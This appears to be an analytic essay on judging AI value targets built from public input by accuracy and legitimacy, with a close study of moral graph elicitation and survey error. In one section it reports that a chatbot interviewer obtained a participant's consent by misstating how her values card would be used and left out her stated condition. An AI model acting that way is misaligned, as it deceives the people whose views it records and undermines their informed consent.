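# Accuracy and legitimacy as standards for AI value targets built from elicited values

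## What a value target is and the two ways to judge it

A value target is a record of human values in a form that developers can use to train an AI system. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call it an alignment target and define it as a data structure that a developer can turn into an objective function, the measure a model is trained to score well on. The record may be a list of written principles, a set of answers that people have ranked, or a graph of linked values. One list in current use is the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it uses the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

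Developers can write such a list themselves, or they can get its contents from the public through elicitation, which is any procedure that draws values out of people, such as a survey, an interview or a deliberation. There are two ways to judge the resulting target. Accuracy is how closely it matches the values people held before, or independently of, being asked. Legitimacy is the standing it has because the people it represents authored it through a fair process. People author a value when they settle on it or endorse it as their own, under conditions that make the act their own. Neither accuracy nor legitimacy guarantees correctness, which is whether the values are in fact good.

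### From a question to a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues first tested their method, moral graph elicitation, in a study of 500 Americans that used a version of the question of how a chatbot should answer someone who is considering an abortion. They divide the work into three stages: eliciting values, reconciling them into a target, and training a model. Other projects made decisions before and between those stages that also affect the result, so it helps to divide the work into six steps.

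Somebody first has to choose the questions. In Klingefjord and colleagues' question about abortion advice, the user is a Christian girl. A version about a married woman of forty with three children would bring other considerations to mind. This choice can make a target inaccurate by skewing the sample of situations. The target may correctly represent what people think about advising the girl but misrepresent what they think about abortion advice in general. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project in which the company's researchers selected the prompts and generated the four answers that participants ranked. It lists as a limitation that the choice of prompts shaped the feedback. The choice can also be unfair because of who made it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) extends pluralism to authority over how a problem is framed and which categories describe it,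 as well as over aggregation, evaluation and appeal. By that standard, women who have faced the decision have a complaint if they could answer the question but had no part in setting it, even if the question is a good one.

Recruitment can also affect both accuracy and legitimacy. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned what they believe was the first language model to learn from principles gathered from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because they relied on a survey company's demographic categories. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilot runs without the screen produced bad data. If the people they screened out think differently about abortion advice, the target misdescribes American adults. Those people could also object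 that they had no say in how a chatbot may advise their daughters, whether or not they have heard of it. A statistician could reduce the inaccuracy by giving extra weight to participants who resemble the missing people, but the missing people would still have had no say.

Participants then answer the question. Huang and colleagues used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. An answer at this step is inaccurate if the participant misread the question, clicked through it, or followed a hint. The researchers had included 21 example statements of their own, seven of them drawn from principles that Anthropic already used for its Claude models. They think the examples probably didn't matter much, because 275 statements remained after moderation. That may be right, but they inferred it from the numbers and did not compare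 the results with a run that used different examples. This step is unfair if some participants' contributions count for less for no good reason. In a study built on the prompts from its earlier project, OpenAI asked participants to rate six ready-made criteria for an answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and let them add their own. No other participant saw the additions, so a woman who wrote that the chatbot should ask whether the girl is safe at home would have been the only person to rate that idea.

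Organisers have more discretion than one might expect when they write the answers down. Huang and colleagues deleted duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, and reworded others to keep them. They also removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that the model could not do so. Suppose a participant says that the girl should talk to her pastor, and the record says that the chatbot should encourage users to consult people they trust. The record is inaccurate because it leaves out part of what the participant said. If nobody showed her the new wording, she also had no chance to reject it, which is unfair even when the paraphrase is perfect. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants whose rankings they were based on.

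The organisers must now reconcile statements that conflict, or at least decide which ones to keep. Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score, its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

The effective cut-off was 0.723. Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300, and 95% of A and 60% of B agree that the chatbot should explain where abortion is legal. Then 84.5% of all participants support the statement, but its score, the product of the two rates, is only 0.57, so it is dropped. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and stays. The omission makes the list inaccurate if it claims to represent what most people think, but not if it claims to represent what both groups accept. The researchers multiplied the rates to protect small groups from the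 majority, which is an argument about fairness. They set the cut-off for more practical reasons. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list, so that the two lists would be comparable and the training more likely to work. A participant whose statement fell just below the cut-off could fairly ask why the length of Anthropic's list should determine whether it was included.

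Finally, a developer trains the model. Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares candidate answers against written principles and its comparisons guide the training. They rewrote each public statement as an instruction to choose one response over another, and left the model to handle conflicts between principles. They had no direct measure of how closely the finished model followed the list. A model that departs from its target can misrepresent people even when the target does not. The typical unfairness at this step is that someone overrules the participants without being accountable to them. OpenAI reviewed its proposals internally against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical constraints. OpenAI, rather than the participants, decided to adopt some, defer others and set others aside, though it may have had good reasons for each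 decision.

### Accuracy, legitimacy and correctness

Organisers of real projects tend to appeal to accuracy and legitimacy together. Huang and colleagues say they kept their editing light to preserve construct validity, which in measurement theory is the extent to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. They also present their method as a possible route to a fair process, because every participant could speak and vote on equal terms. Three imaginary cases show that accuracy and legitimacy differ from each other and from correctness.

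Suppose a company models each citizen from their messages and past votes, asks the models about abortion, and compiles a list of principles from the replies. A later survey confirms nearly all of it. Part of the technique already exists. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, studies "digital twins", language models personalised to represent a citizen's political preferences, though it presents them as assistants that help citizens express their views. The company's list would be accurate, but nobody would have authorised it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains this gap by contrasting AI inference with voting. A voter decides for herself how her preference counts, whereas an AI system infers weights from her language in a way she can hardly inspect. More data would not close the gap, but asking her permission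 might, even if the list stayed the same.

Suppose a hundred people, drawn by lot and free to call their own witnesses, spend four weekends on the same question. At first, some want the chatbot to tell the girl that abortion is wrong, and others want it to tell her that the choice is hers. By the end, they agree that it should first find out what she has already decided and whom she can talk to, and each of them endorses the wording. This principle matches nobody's earlier view, so it fails the test of accuracy, yet it still seems to be theirs. A defender of accuracy can reply that the members held this value all along and only lacked words for it. That may be true of some of them, but showing it requires evidence beyond the fact that they now agree.

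In the last case, nearly everyone in a town believes that a chatbot should conceal legal options from unmarried women. The town runs an open and equal process, the women take part, and the resulting target matches exactly what people believed beforehand. The target is accurate and comes from a fair procedure, but it is still a bad target. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with people's aspirations, says that the legitimacy of a norm-making process is distinct from the quality of its norms, and notes that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats preferences as evidence for alignment but denies that they are its final standard. Some theorists would build limits into legitimacy itself, so that no procedure could authorise a rule like the town's. Drawing those limits would still require a view about which rules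 are wrong.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why aiming only at correctness is not straightforward. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone could find it. A developer therefore cannot justify a contested rule simply by showing that it is true. Democratic approaches try to offer a political justification instead, which is that the people affected had a say. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish two reasons for involving them. Participation might lead to better results, in which case it serves correctness or people's interests. Or it might prevent some people from exercising illegitimate authority over others, or coercing them, which would matter even if experts produced equally good rules.

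Legitimacy in this sense also differs from perceived legitimacy, which is people's own report that a process or result is fair. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among the governed that power is rightful. He warns that treating a system as legitimate because it is well aligned "mistakes performance for authorization", and this warning applies to both senses of legitimacy. Klingefjord and colleagues ask that the people a model affects recognise and endorse the values in its target, which is close to Abiri's sense. But people can be content with a process that cheated them, or resent one that treated them well, so their approval is evidence of legitimacy, but legitimacy cannot consist of approval alone.

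### Why the standards seem to coincide

In a census, accuracy and fairness nearly coincide. If officials skip a district, they miscount the population and treat the district unfairly, and visiting it corrects both. Elicitation is similar if we think of it as recording values that people already hold and carrying them unchanged into the target. Leaving someone out or misstating her value is then both a measurement error and an injustice. The company with its models of citizens shows that accuracy is not quite enough even here, but the company lacks only permission and does not need to change the content of its list.

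Accuracy is harder to judge if an interview creates part of the value it records. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person assembles it on the spot instead of retrieving it from memory, and the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in some hard choices a person can create a reason by committing to one side. Suppose a participant has never thought about chatbots and abortion. After fifteen minutes of questions, she says that what matters is for the girl to hear from someone who has faced the same decision. If she had no view before the interview, there is no earlier view for the record to match, and a second, equally fair interview might have led to a different answer. We can still check her answer against other things she cares about, but several different answers may pass that check. We can also still judge legitimacy by asking whether she settled the matter herself. A leading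 question would then do more than distort her answer, because whoever wrote it would have helped create the value recorded as hers.

Unstable answers alone do not show that this happens. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, on projects that tested ways of collecting public input, reports that many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Careless answers would produce that pattern, but so would real changes of mind or views made up on the spot.

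### What alignment research means by "values"

Most published work on value alignment doesn't examine the issue. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues scored 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 against a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this approach as preferentism, the view that aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences as far as possible, and aligning it with many people means doing the same for their aggregated preferences.

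*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what the substitution loses. A teacher has always refused extensions, so her digital assistant refuses one to a student with a family emergency, though she would have granted it. The assistant had her past choices but not her concern for students, which would have outweighed her rule in this case.

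Two more figures from Smart and colleagues bear on the idea that elicitation records values. They scored 90% of the papers as treating values as measurable, meaning that researchers can capture them as data with negligible loss of precision. They scored 53% as treating values as static, which includes papers that gave no account of how values change. The first figure is much more reliable, because pairs of readers agreed on measurability 88.8% of the time but on static versus dynamic only 51.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed on whether a paper defined values at all 75.1% of the time.

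Smart and colleagues' sample will also be rich in preference data, because they collected work that cited four highly cited papers, three of them on training models from human feedback. It includes no work from 2025 or 2026. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a separate literature survey, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, which leaves more room for values to develop.

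The most important finding for legitimacy is that 91% of the papers named no specific group whose values the system should follow. Without a named group, there is nobody who could have authored the target or whose earlier views could test its accuracy. Smart and colleagues quote one paper in which the OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions candidly wrote that they had aligned it with the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

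## A worked case: moral graph elicitation

Moral graph elicitation avoids two of the gaps that Smart and colleagues found in the alignment literature. Klingefjord and colleagues specify whose values they collected (those of a sample of Americans representative by age, sex and political affiliation) and define what they mean by a value. They also published a complete interview with one participant, so readers can judge the process as well as its results.

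In moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in a difficult situation and summarizes the answer in a short text called a values card. Other participants then judge whether one card is wiser than another. The cards and judgements form a network called the moral graph. A developer would train a model on the cards that rank highest in it.

### Values as patterns of attention

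The definition starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose someone wants a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend, so she looks for one that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something she cares about in friendship, while being open is just a condition for having dinner there.

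Klingefjord and colleagues use the term attentional policy for any criterion that a person attends to when choosing. A policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well, and not only a means to something else. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. The values card lists these policies with a title and a short summary. Two people who both say they value honesty may get different cards if one looks for weak evidence behind her own claims and the other looks for ways a listener could misunderstand her.

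Much of what people say about abortion is not a value by this definition. "Abortion is murder" counts as an ideological statement, and "talk to your pastor" as a rule. The researchers want to find the values behind such answers because people can pick up slogans from their peers, and two people with opposed slogans may attend to similar things when they advise a friend. They also expect values in their sense to be harder to fake or to instil with a speech, since people learn what to attend to by making choices that way. This is a plausible empirical claim, and it suggests testing the accuracy of people's cards against their past choices, which the trial did not do.

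The definition also limits what the target can accurately represent. A participant may have believed for thirty years that abortion is wrong, but her card will not include that belief unless the interview turns it into something she attends to.

### The interview and the card

Participants chose one of three situations: a Christian girl asking about abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the slogan protects. It could also ask about similar choices, a time when the participant had lived by the value, or what someone she admired would pay attention to. It then checked that the policies were constitutive, and a separate prompt turned them into a card, which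 the participant could revise until she was satisfied.

Many participants say nearly the same thing, and the graph has to represent them as sharing a value. Before showing a participant her new card, the software therefore searches a pool of existing cards for similar ones and uses a prompt to check whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards match only if someone following one would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other, and each author would feel that the other's card fully captured what she cared about. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents her. Otherwise her own card joins the pool.

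This is better than the silent rewording by Huang and colleagues, because the participant at least gets to react. But she reacts to a text that began in someone else's interview, and she cannot compare it with the card she would otherwise have received. If she says it represents her well, that is weaker evidence than if she had picked it over her own card.

### Judging which value is wiser

The next step is to collect comparisons of which values are wiser, because the cards alone don't determine which value a model should follow. Value A is wiser than value B in a given context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs to choose by B, for instance because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with something else that matters.

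Most people would find that hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a story about an imaginary person who moves from one value to the other. In an example about parenting, the person starts with a card about inspiring discipline and ends with one about igniting curiosity. The model first identifies what both values are really about, which is a sense of achievement and personal growth. It then says the person has realised that curiosity can drive growth better than discipline alone. Finally, it explains how the old policies carry over. For example, a parent who used to look for role models of discipline can now look for role models of curiosity. Each participant reads three such stories and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an edge, a one-way link from the less wise card to the wiser one that applies in a particular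 context, such as "when advising someone in distress".

Each edge in the final graph rests on few judgements. Five hundred people reading three stories each make at most 1,500 judgements, an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 edges. The software also shows participants the stories closest to their own values, so the people who judge a particular edge are not a random selection and may not represent Americans well, even if the full sample of 500 does.

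The stories are a bigger worry. The researchers designed them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a good writer can make many moves look like that. An obvious check is to write an equally persuasive story about a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline and show it to a separate group. If most of that group also said the parent had become wiser, the votes would reflect how persuasive the stories are. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report such a comparison, but they acknowledge that the model could bias this step and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' own conversations.

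### How the graph counts indirect votes

The researchers used PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. PageRank gives a web page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it, and in a moral graph it gives a card a high score if people consider it wiser than other high-scoring cards.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the research group's first report on the trial, describes a chain of three values that can serve as an example. Participants thought that helping people find a mentor, or explore their options, was wiser than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints. They thought that helping people think critically about the viewpoints was wiser still. Call the three values List, Mentor and Critique, with one edge from List to Mentor and one from Mentor to Critique. The standard formula for the score of a value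 v is

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/L(u)

where N is the number of values, the sum runs over every value u with an edge to v, L(u) is the number of edges leaving u, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing edge, such as Critique, shares its score equally among all the values.

Each value therefore receives the same basic amount, b, plus 0.85 of the score of the value below it:

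- List = b
- Mentor = b + 0.85 × b = 1.85b
- Critique = b + 0.85 × 1.85b ≈ 2.57b

The scores add up to 1, so b is about 0.18, and the values score 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47. Suppose 40 people voted for the move from List to Mentor and only 12 for the move from Mentor to Critique. A count of direct votes would put Mentor first. If each edge counts equally, PageRank puts Critique first, because everything that supports Mentor also supports whatever is wiser than Mentor.

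The 40 people therefore helped Critique win, although many of them may never have compared it with Mentor. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruiting for an unusual job by asking everyone for a referral and following the chain, instead of asking everyone to vote for a candidate. The comparison is good, but it depends on the judgements being transitive, meaning that someone who ranks Mentor above List, and accepts that others rank Critique above Mentor, would also rank Critique above List. Transitivity can fail because a participant may have chosen Mentor out of a belief that the girl should not have to face the decision alone, and Critique does not address that concern.

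An indirect vote is a prediction of what a participant would say if asked. Organisers could test its accuracy by asking a few dozen people. For legitimacy, it is more like a proxy vote. A participant can reasonably let others build on her judgement, but someone should first explain to her that her vote will work this way.

### Pairs without an edge

Some pairs of values have no edge between them. In the parenting case, participants agreed that curiosity was wiser than discipline, but when curiosity was compared with a healthy family environment, they did not agree that either was better. The researchers explain that a parent who moved from curiosity to family life would be shifting her focus to a different good, not finding a better way to pursue the same one. Chang might say that the two values are on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally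 good.

A missing edge does not establish this, however. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 edges cover less than 3% of them. A pair may lack an edge because participants considered both values and ranked neither above the other, because they disagreed, because too few of them voted, or because GPT-4 never wrote a story about it. All four look the same in the graph. An accurate record of which values people refuse to rank would also have to include the votes on pairs without edges.

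Open disagreement seems to have been rare. The Meaning Alignment Institute counted 71 potential edges with enough votes and dropped two because participants disagreed about the direction. Its rule at that stage was stricter than a majority vote. Participants could also answer that the person had become less wise or that the values were unrelated, and the researchers discarded edges where the answers varied too much. The 2024 paper reports 100 edges and describes a simple majority rule, which may explain the larger number. According to the paper, the researchers left out unresolvable conflicts about 4% of the time and also ignored the edges of one small cycle, where the judgements led back to the starting value.

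Most of the disagreement disappeared before any votes were discarded, when the interviews replaced opinions about abortion with descriptions of how to advise someone. Republicans and Democrats who agree that a chatbot should help the girl examine her confusion have not thereby agreed about abortion, and the institute does not claim that they have. Where no edge connects two values, the model would use its own discretion. Klingefjord and colleagues call this pluralistic, which seems fair if participants want both values to remain available, but if participants weren't asked, it leaves the decision to the developer.

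### What the trial found

Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card, including people who had started with a slogan. These figures show that the procedure is practical, but not whether the cards are accurate.

The most relevant figure for accuracy is that 95% of participants felt their card, after merging, represented them well. But they judged it after the interview, and someone who had formed a view during the questions would recognise it on the card as readily as someone who had held it for years. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that people thought the cards represented what they cared about better than their own first answers did. That is encouraging if the first answers were clumsy attempts to express the same thing, but we would also expect it if people had changed their minds.

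Other researchers have used stronger tests. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game about privacy, and a language model inferred their values from it. A few days later they answered ten yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compared the answers with the model's predictions. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared a profile that a language model had extracted from their conversations with one obtained manually, without knowing which was which. Neither test would catch every error, but a profile could fail either one. The moral graph trial had no measurement before the interview and no follow-up measurement.

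Most of its other results concern perceived legitimacy. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, 75.2% gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3% learned something about other people's values. For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations on Polis, with 300 people in each. One repeated Huang and colleagues' question about rules for a chatbot, starting from 25 of their example statements. The other asked about the girl and abortion, starting from 25 participants' opening answers in the chatbot interviews. Participants rated statements on a five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counting as agreement. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every relevant question. The researchers describe these questions as covering whether people's submissions captured what they cared about, whether they trusted the process, and whether they expected their contributions to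 reach the right place in the result.

These questions are worth asking, but trust and recognition are only close to fairness, not the same thing. The comparison is also imperfect because the two groups started with different material. One group spent 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer and then read tidy cards written by GPT-4. The people in the abortion deliberation on Polis began with raw first answers, which may well have included slogans. Participants could prefer the first process because they liked the interviewer and the cards were better written. A fairer comparison would give a third group the same interview and then combine the results by a simple vote.

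Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether participants thought the right group had been consulted, or what people would think of a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people dislike.

Two further results concern the quality of the values, and the first is about expertise. The researchers used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which the participant said that she had had or considered an abortion, and 22% of them led to the same card, "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more edges, this card rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find experts without choosing them in advance. This is one card on one topic, but it shows that PageRank and popular support can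 rank values differently. If the target is supposed to reflect what most people currently think, the direct count is the more accurate guide. A defender of PageRank has to argue that its ranking is wiser, which is a claim about correctness.

The other result concerns whether cards apply beyond the scenario they came from. When asked which cards would be wise to use, participants chose those from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and those from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the values generalise. But the software had selected cards similar to the participant's own. General wording would also produce the same result, since a card about helping people think clearly suits almost any conversation.

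### One figure, four descriptions

The most quoted result is that 89% considered something fair, but descriptions of the result differ on what that was. One description comes from *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues for aligning AI systems and institutions together. Its core contributors include all three inventors of the moral graph.

| Where it appears | Who answered | What 89% agreed with |
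|---|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues, abstract | Participants, including those whose value did not win | The final moral graph was fair |
| Same paper, section 5.6 | All participants | Their own value had a fair position, between one that others considered wiser and one they considered less wise |
| Same paper, appendix A.4 | Participants whose own value was "less wise" | They endorsed the winning value ahead of their own |
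| Edelman and colleagues, case study | A representative sample of Americans | Both the process and the output were fair |

A participant could agree with one of these and not with another. She might accept that a card with more support should rank above hers and still prefer her own, just as a voter can accept an election her candidate lost. Or she might endorse the wiser card but think it unfair that GPT-4 wrote the stories. She also saw only two neighbouring cards, so her answer is little evidence about the fairness of the other 82.

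Section 5.6 is probably the best guide to the question participants answered, since it describes the question in the most detail and the appendix refers back to it. Its description cannot be exactly right for every participant, because a card at the top of the graph has no wiser neighbour. If it is broadly right, the 89% is evidence of a narrow kind of perceived legitimacy.

The discrepancy matters because other claims depend on the appendix's version. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser than theirs. On that basis, they say that transitivity seems to hold for at least one step, and they hope that people could check the moral reasoning of a much more capable AI system. But participants can think their card's position is fair without endorsing the card above it. The researchers could resolve the discrepancy by publishing the exact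 question and the answers broken down by the position of each participant's card.

### A snapshot or a way of deciding

Klingefjord and colleagues describe their aim in two ways that suggest different standards. They want to "take a snapshot of what humans care about" and train a model to care about the same things. This suggests accuracy, since a snapshot is good if it resembles its subject. They also argue for legitimacy, writing that "it matters how we come up with the answer" because the people and institutions that use AI systems should broadly endorse what the systems are trying to do.

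The aims are compatible as long as the interview doesn't change people's values. But it seems to do more than record them, and the researchers welcome this. They report that participants came away with a better idea of what was important to them, and the Meaning Alignment Institute says 71% found that the process clarified their thinking. Participants could have given these answers whether they had put an old conviction into words or formed a new one during the conversation. To tell the two apart, researchers could record a participant's view beforehand, or have two interviewers question her separately and see whether they arrive at the same card.

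Edelman and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in other methods. They warn that when a record of someone's values comes out of a long dialogue with a model, it is hard to distinguish what the user would have said herself from suggestions she merely accepted. Their remedy is what they call thick models of value, structured representations that restrict what can count as a value. The moral graph is one of their main examples. Its structure can filter out a slogan or a passing whim, because neither has the form of a constitutive attentional policy, but not an interviewer's suggestion that does. GPT-4, the interviewer, is also better at using that form than any participant.

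### The interview with a Christian participant

The published transcript is a useful test because it begins with the answer about abortion that the researchers, using a prompt, rated most ideological. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion, because life is sacred, the baby has a soul, and it would be murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, she cited the commandment against killing.

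When the chatbot asked again, she told it that she had once thought she was pregnant. She was in college and already a Christian, and she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. The chatbot replied that she had seemed torn between her situation and her faith, which she had not said. She then said that she had since matured in her faith and no longer considered herself pro-choice. She now thought about how others would feel, and she remembered how scared she had been. She turned to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both in nearly the same words.

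The card that followed was titled "Religious Adherence" and said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. Its policies included looking for feelings of loyalty and blessing, neither of which she had mentioned. Nothing on the card referred to killing, the soul or concern for other people.

She approved it at first, "as long as the person is a Christian". She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She still refused, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot then told her that the purpose was to guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, and asked whether the card was accurate given that purpose. She said yes, but only with fellow Christians. The chatbot thanked her for submitting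 her value. The card in the transcript omits her condition.

The card correctly records her belief that people like her should act according to their faith. But it gets the scope wrong, which she stated three times, and omits the reason she gave first and most forcefully. The researchers could reply that their method collects ways of attending to a choice, not doctrines about abortion, and that the girl in the question is a Christian anyway. The graph could also have expressed the scope as a context, such as "when the user is a Christian". But a language model writes the contexts from the scenarios, so she could not add one directly.

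The exchange does worse on legitimacy. The chatbot got her to agree by telling her that the card would affect only her own conversations. But the researchers were collecting cards for a shared graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute says it wants one model that people of all political groups and cultures can consider wise. She therefore consented based on a false description of how the card would be used. Adding the missing condition would have made the card more accurate, but her consent would still have been uninformed. The chatbot would also have had to tell her what the card was for, and she might then have declined to submit it.

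Klingefjord and colleagues count the interview as a success because it turned an ideological answer into something more personal. They add that the card belongs to a branch of the graph whose winning value is "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. As worded, that value could apply to a Muslim as easily as to a Christian. Many people would consider it a better principle for a public chatbot than hers. They may be right, but being more correct doesn't make the card hers.

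This is one deliberately difficult interview out of roughly 500, so we cannot use it to estimate how often the chatbot misled people. It does show how a participant could state a condition that the process did not take into account and still appear among the satisfied majority in the survey. The Meaning Alignment Institute admits in a footnote that some rules have no underlying value, and that the chatbot then tends to find "something else that really matters to the user". An organiser aiming for accuracy would want to record those cases separately, because what the chatbot finds is not what the participant came to say.

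### Limits and later work

The researchers list several other limits. They had tested the method only in the United States. It takes more of participants' time than simpler methods and requires more computing than Polis. It also can't resolve conflicts that are really about power, which they expect to show up as cycles. For these, they suggest voting or separate personalised models. They also asked people which values *they* would use in responding, although a person may want a chatbot to behave differently from a human adviser. A participant who would hug a frightened friend and talk about her own abortion might not want a machine to imitate either, so even a perfect record of how she gives advice could be the wrong target.

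The trial ended before any model was trained on the moral graph. In 2024 the researchers were fine-tuning a model on a new and larger graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute had earlier hoped to cover 100 situations with participants from around the world. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data, fine-tune an open model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the result. The institute also lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" among its funded projects. So far, this work does not appear to have produced a later graph from a larger public sample or a model trained on the original graph. Edelman and colleagues still relied on the original trial in 2025, and they listed whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations as an open question.

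The closest thing to a trained model is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that marks which parts of its answers follow which attentional policy. The institute trained it on synthetic conversations, using a chain of prompts to identify what was important to attend to in each user's situation. The model uses the format of the values card, but not the 500 people's cards or their judgements about which were wiser. A user can therefore see which considerations shaped an answer but cannot trace them to anyone who held them.

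## Accuracy: measuring values people already hold

If accuracy is the right standard, an answer matters only as evidence of values the person held before being asked. A patient has a blood pressure even though two readings usually differ and some patients' readings rise just because they are in a clinic. The most ambitious defenders of accuracy think values are similar. In their view, people hold values steadily and change them for reasons, so when answers vary for no reason, the variation comes from errors in answering.

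Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, defend a similar view about political surveys, using evidence from 59 surveys. They report that about 25% of respondents give a different answer when a researcher asks the same question again, even if nothing relevant has changed and they don't remember the first time. A related presentation, *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, concludes that people have "stable preferences, changing only with reason, and error-prone survey responses". A trade-press report on the paper, PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, adds that neither better wording nor stricter screening of respondents made much difference.

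This makes it unlikely that bad questions or lazy respondents explain most of the changes, but it doesn't yet show that people hold a stable preference. Better wording would not make answers much more stable if people put together a fresh answer each time, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) suggested in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*.

### Two kinds of error

The measurement model behind the accuracy standard is

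report = held value + systematic bias + random error

Suppose an interviewer asks a participant how strongly, from 0 to 10, a chatbot should encourage the Christian girl to talk to her parents. The participant's settled view is 7, but she reports 6, because a passage about close families before the question raises her answer by 1 and her tiredness that day lowers it by 2. If the interviewer asks again the next day, the effect of tiredness will probably be different, but the passage will still add 1 as long as it comes before the question.

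Repeating a question reveals random error but not bias, since a leading question can produce the same wrong answer every time. Comparing two methods reveals a difference between their biases, though any bias they share stays hidden. Outside the interview, organisers can also check whether a report predicts what the person later chooses, or show her the finished record and ask whether she recognises her values in it.

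With a yes/no question, random error is a probability p of giving the answer that doesn't match one's view. A person changes her answer when exactly one of her two answers is wrong. If the errors are independent,

P(change) = 2p(1 − p)

If 20% of people change their answer when asked again, each answer has about an 11% chance of being wrong (p ≈ 0.11). This is lower than 20% because either of the two answers could be the wrong one. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the error rate to about 3.5%.

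Larger samples also help, but they don't remove the bias caused by random errors. Suppose 80% of the public think that the chatbot should explain where abortion is legal. If 89% of these people say yes, and so do 11% of everyone else, the total is 73%. A survey of 100 people will usually come within 9 points of that figure, and a survey of 10,000 within 1 point, but 73% is still too low. Organisers who have measured the change rate can work back from 73% to 80%. Even if they don't, random errors that are equally likely in both directions can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it.

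Suppose one interview format yields 60% support and another yields 40%. With 10,000 people in each, both figures are precise to within a point, but the 20-point gap remains. Correcting for random error would widen it to about 26 points, because random error pulls both figures towards 50%. Averaging the two formats gives the right answer only if they err by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the answers alone can't show whether they do. The organisers need other evidence, such as which group's answers better predict their later behaviour. Participants may also have had no view until the format supplied one, in which case there is no correct figure to find.

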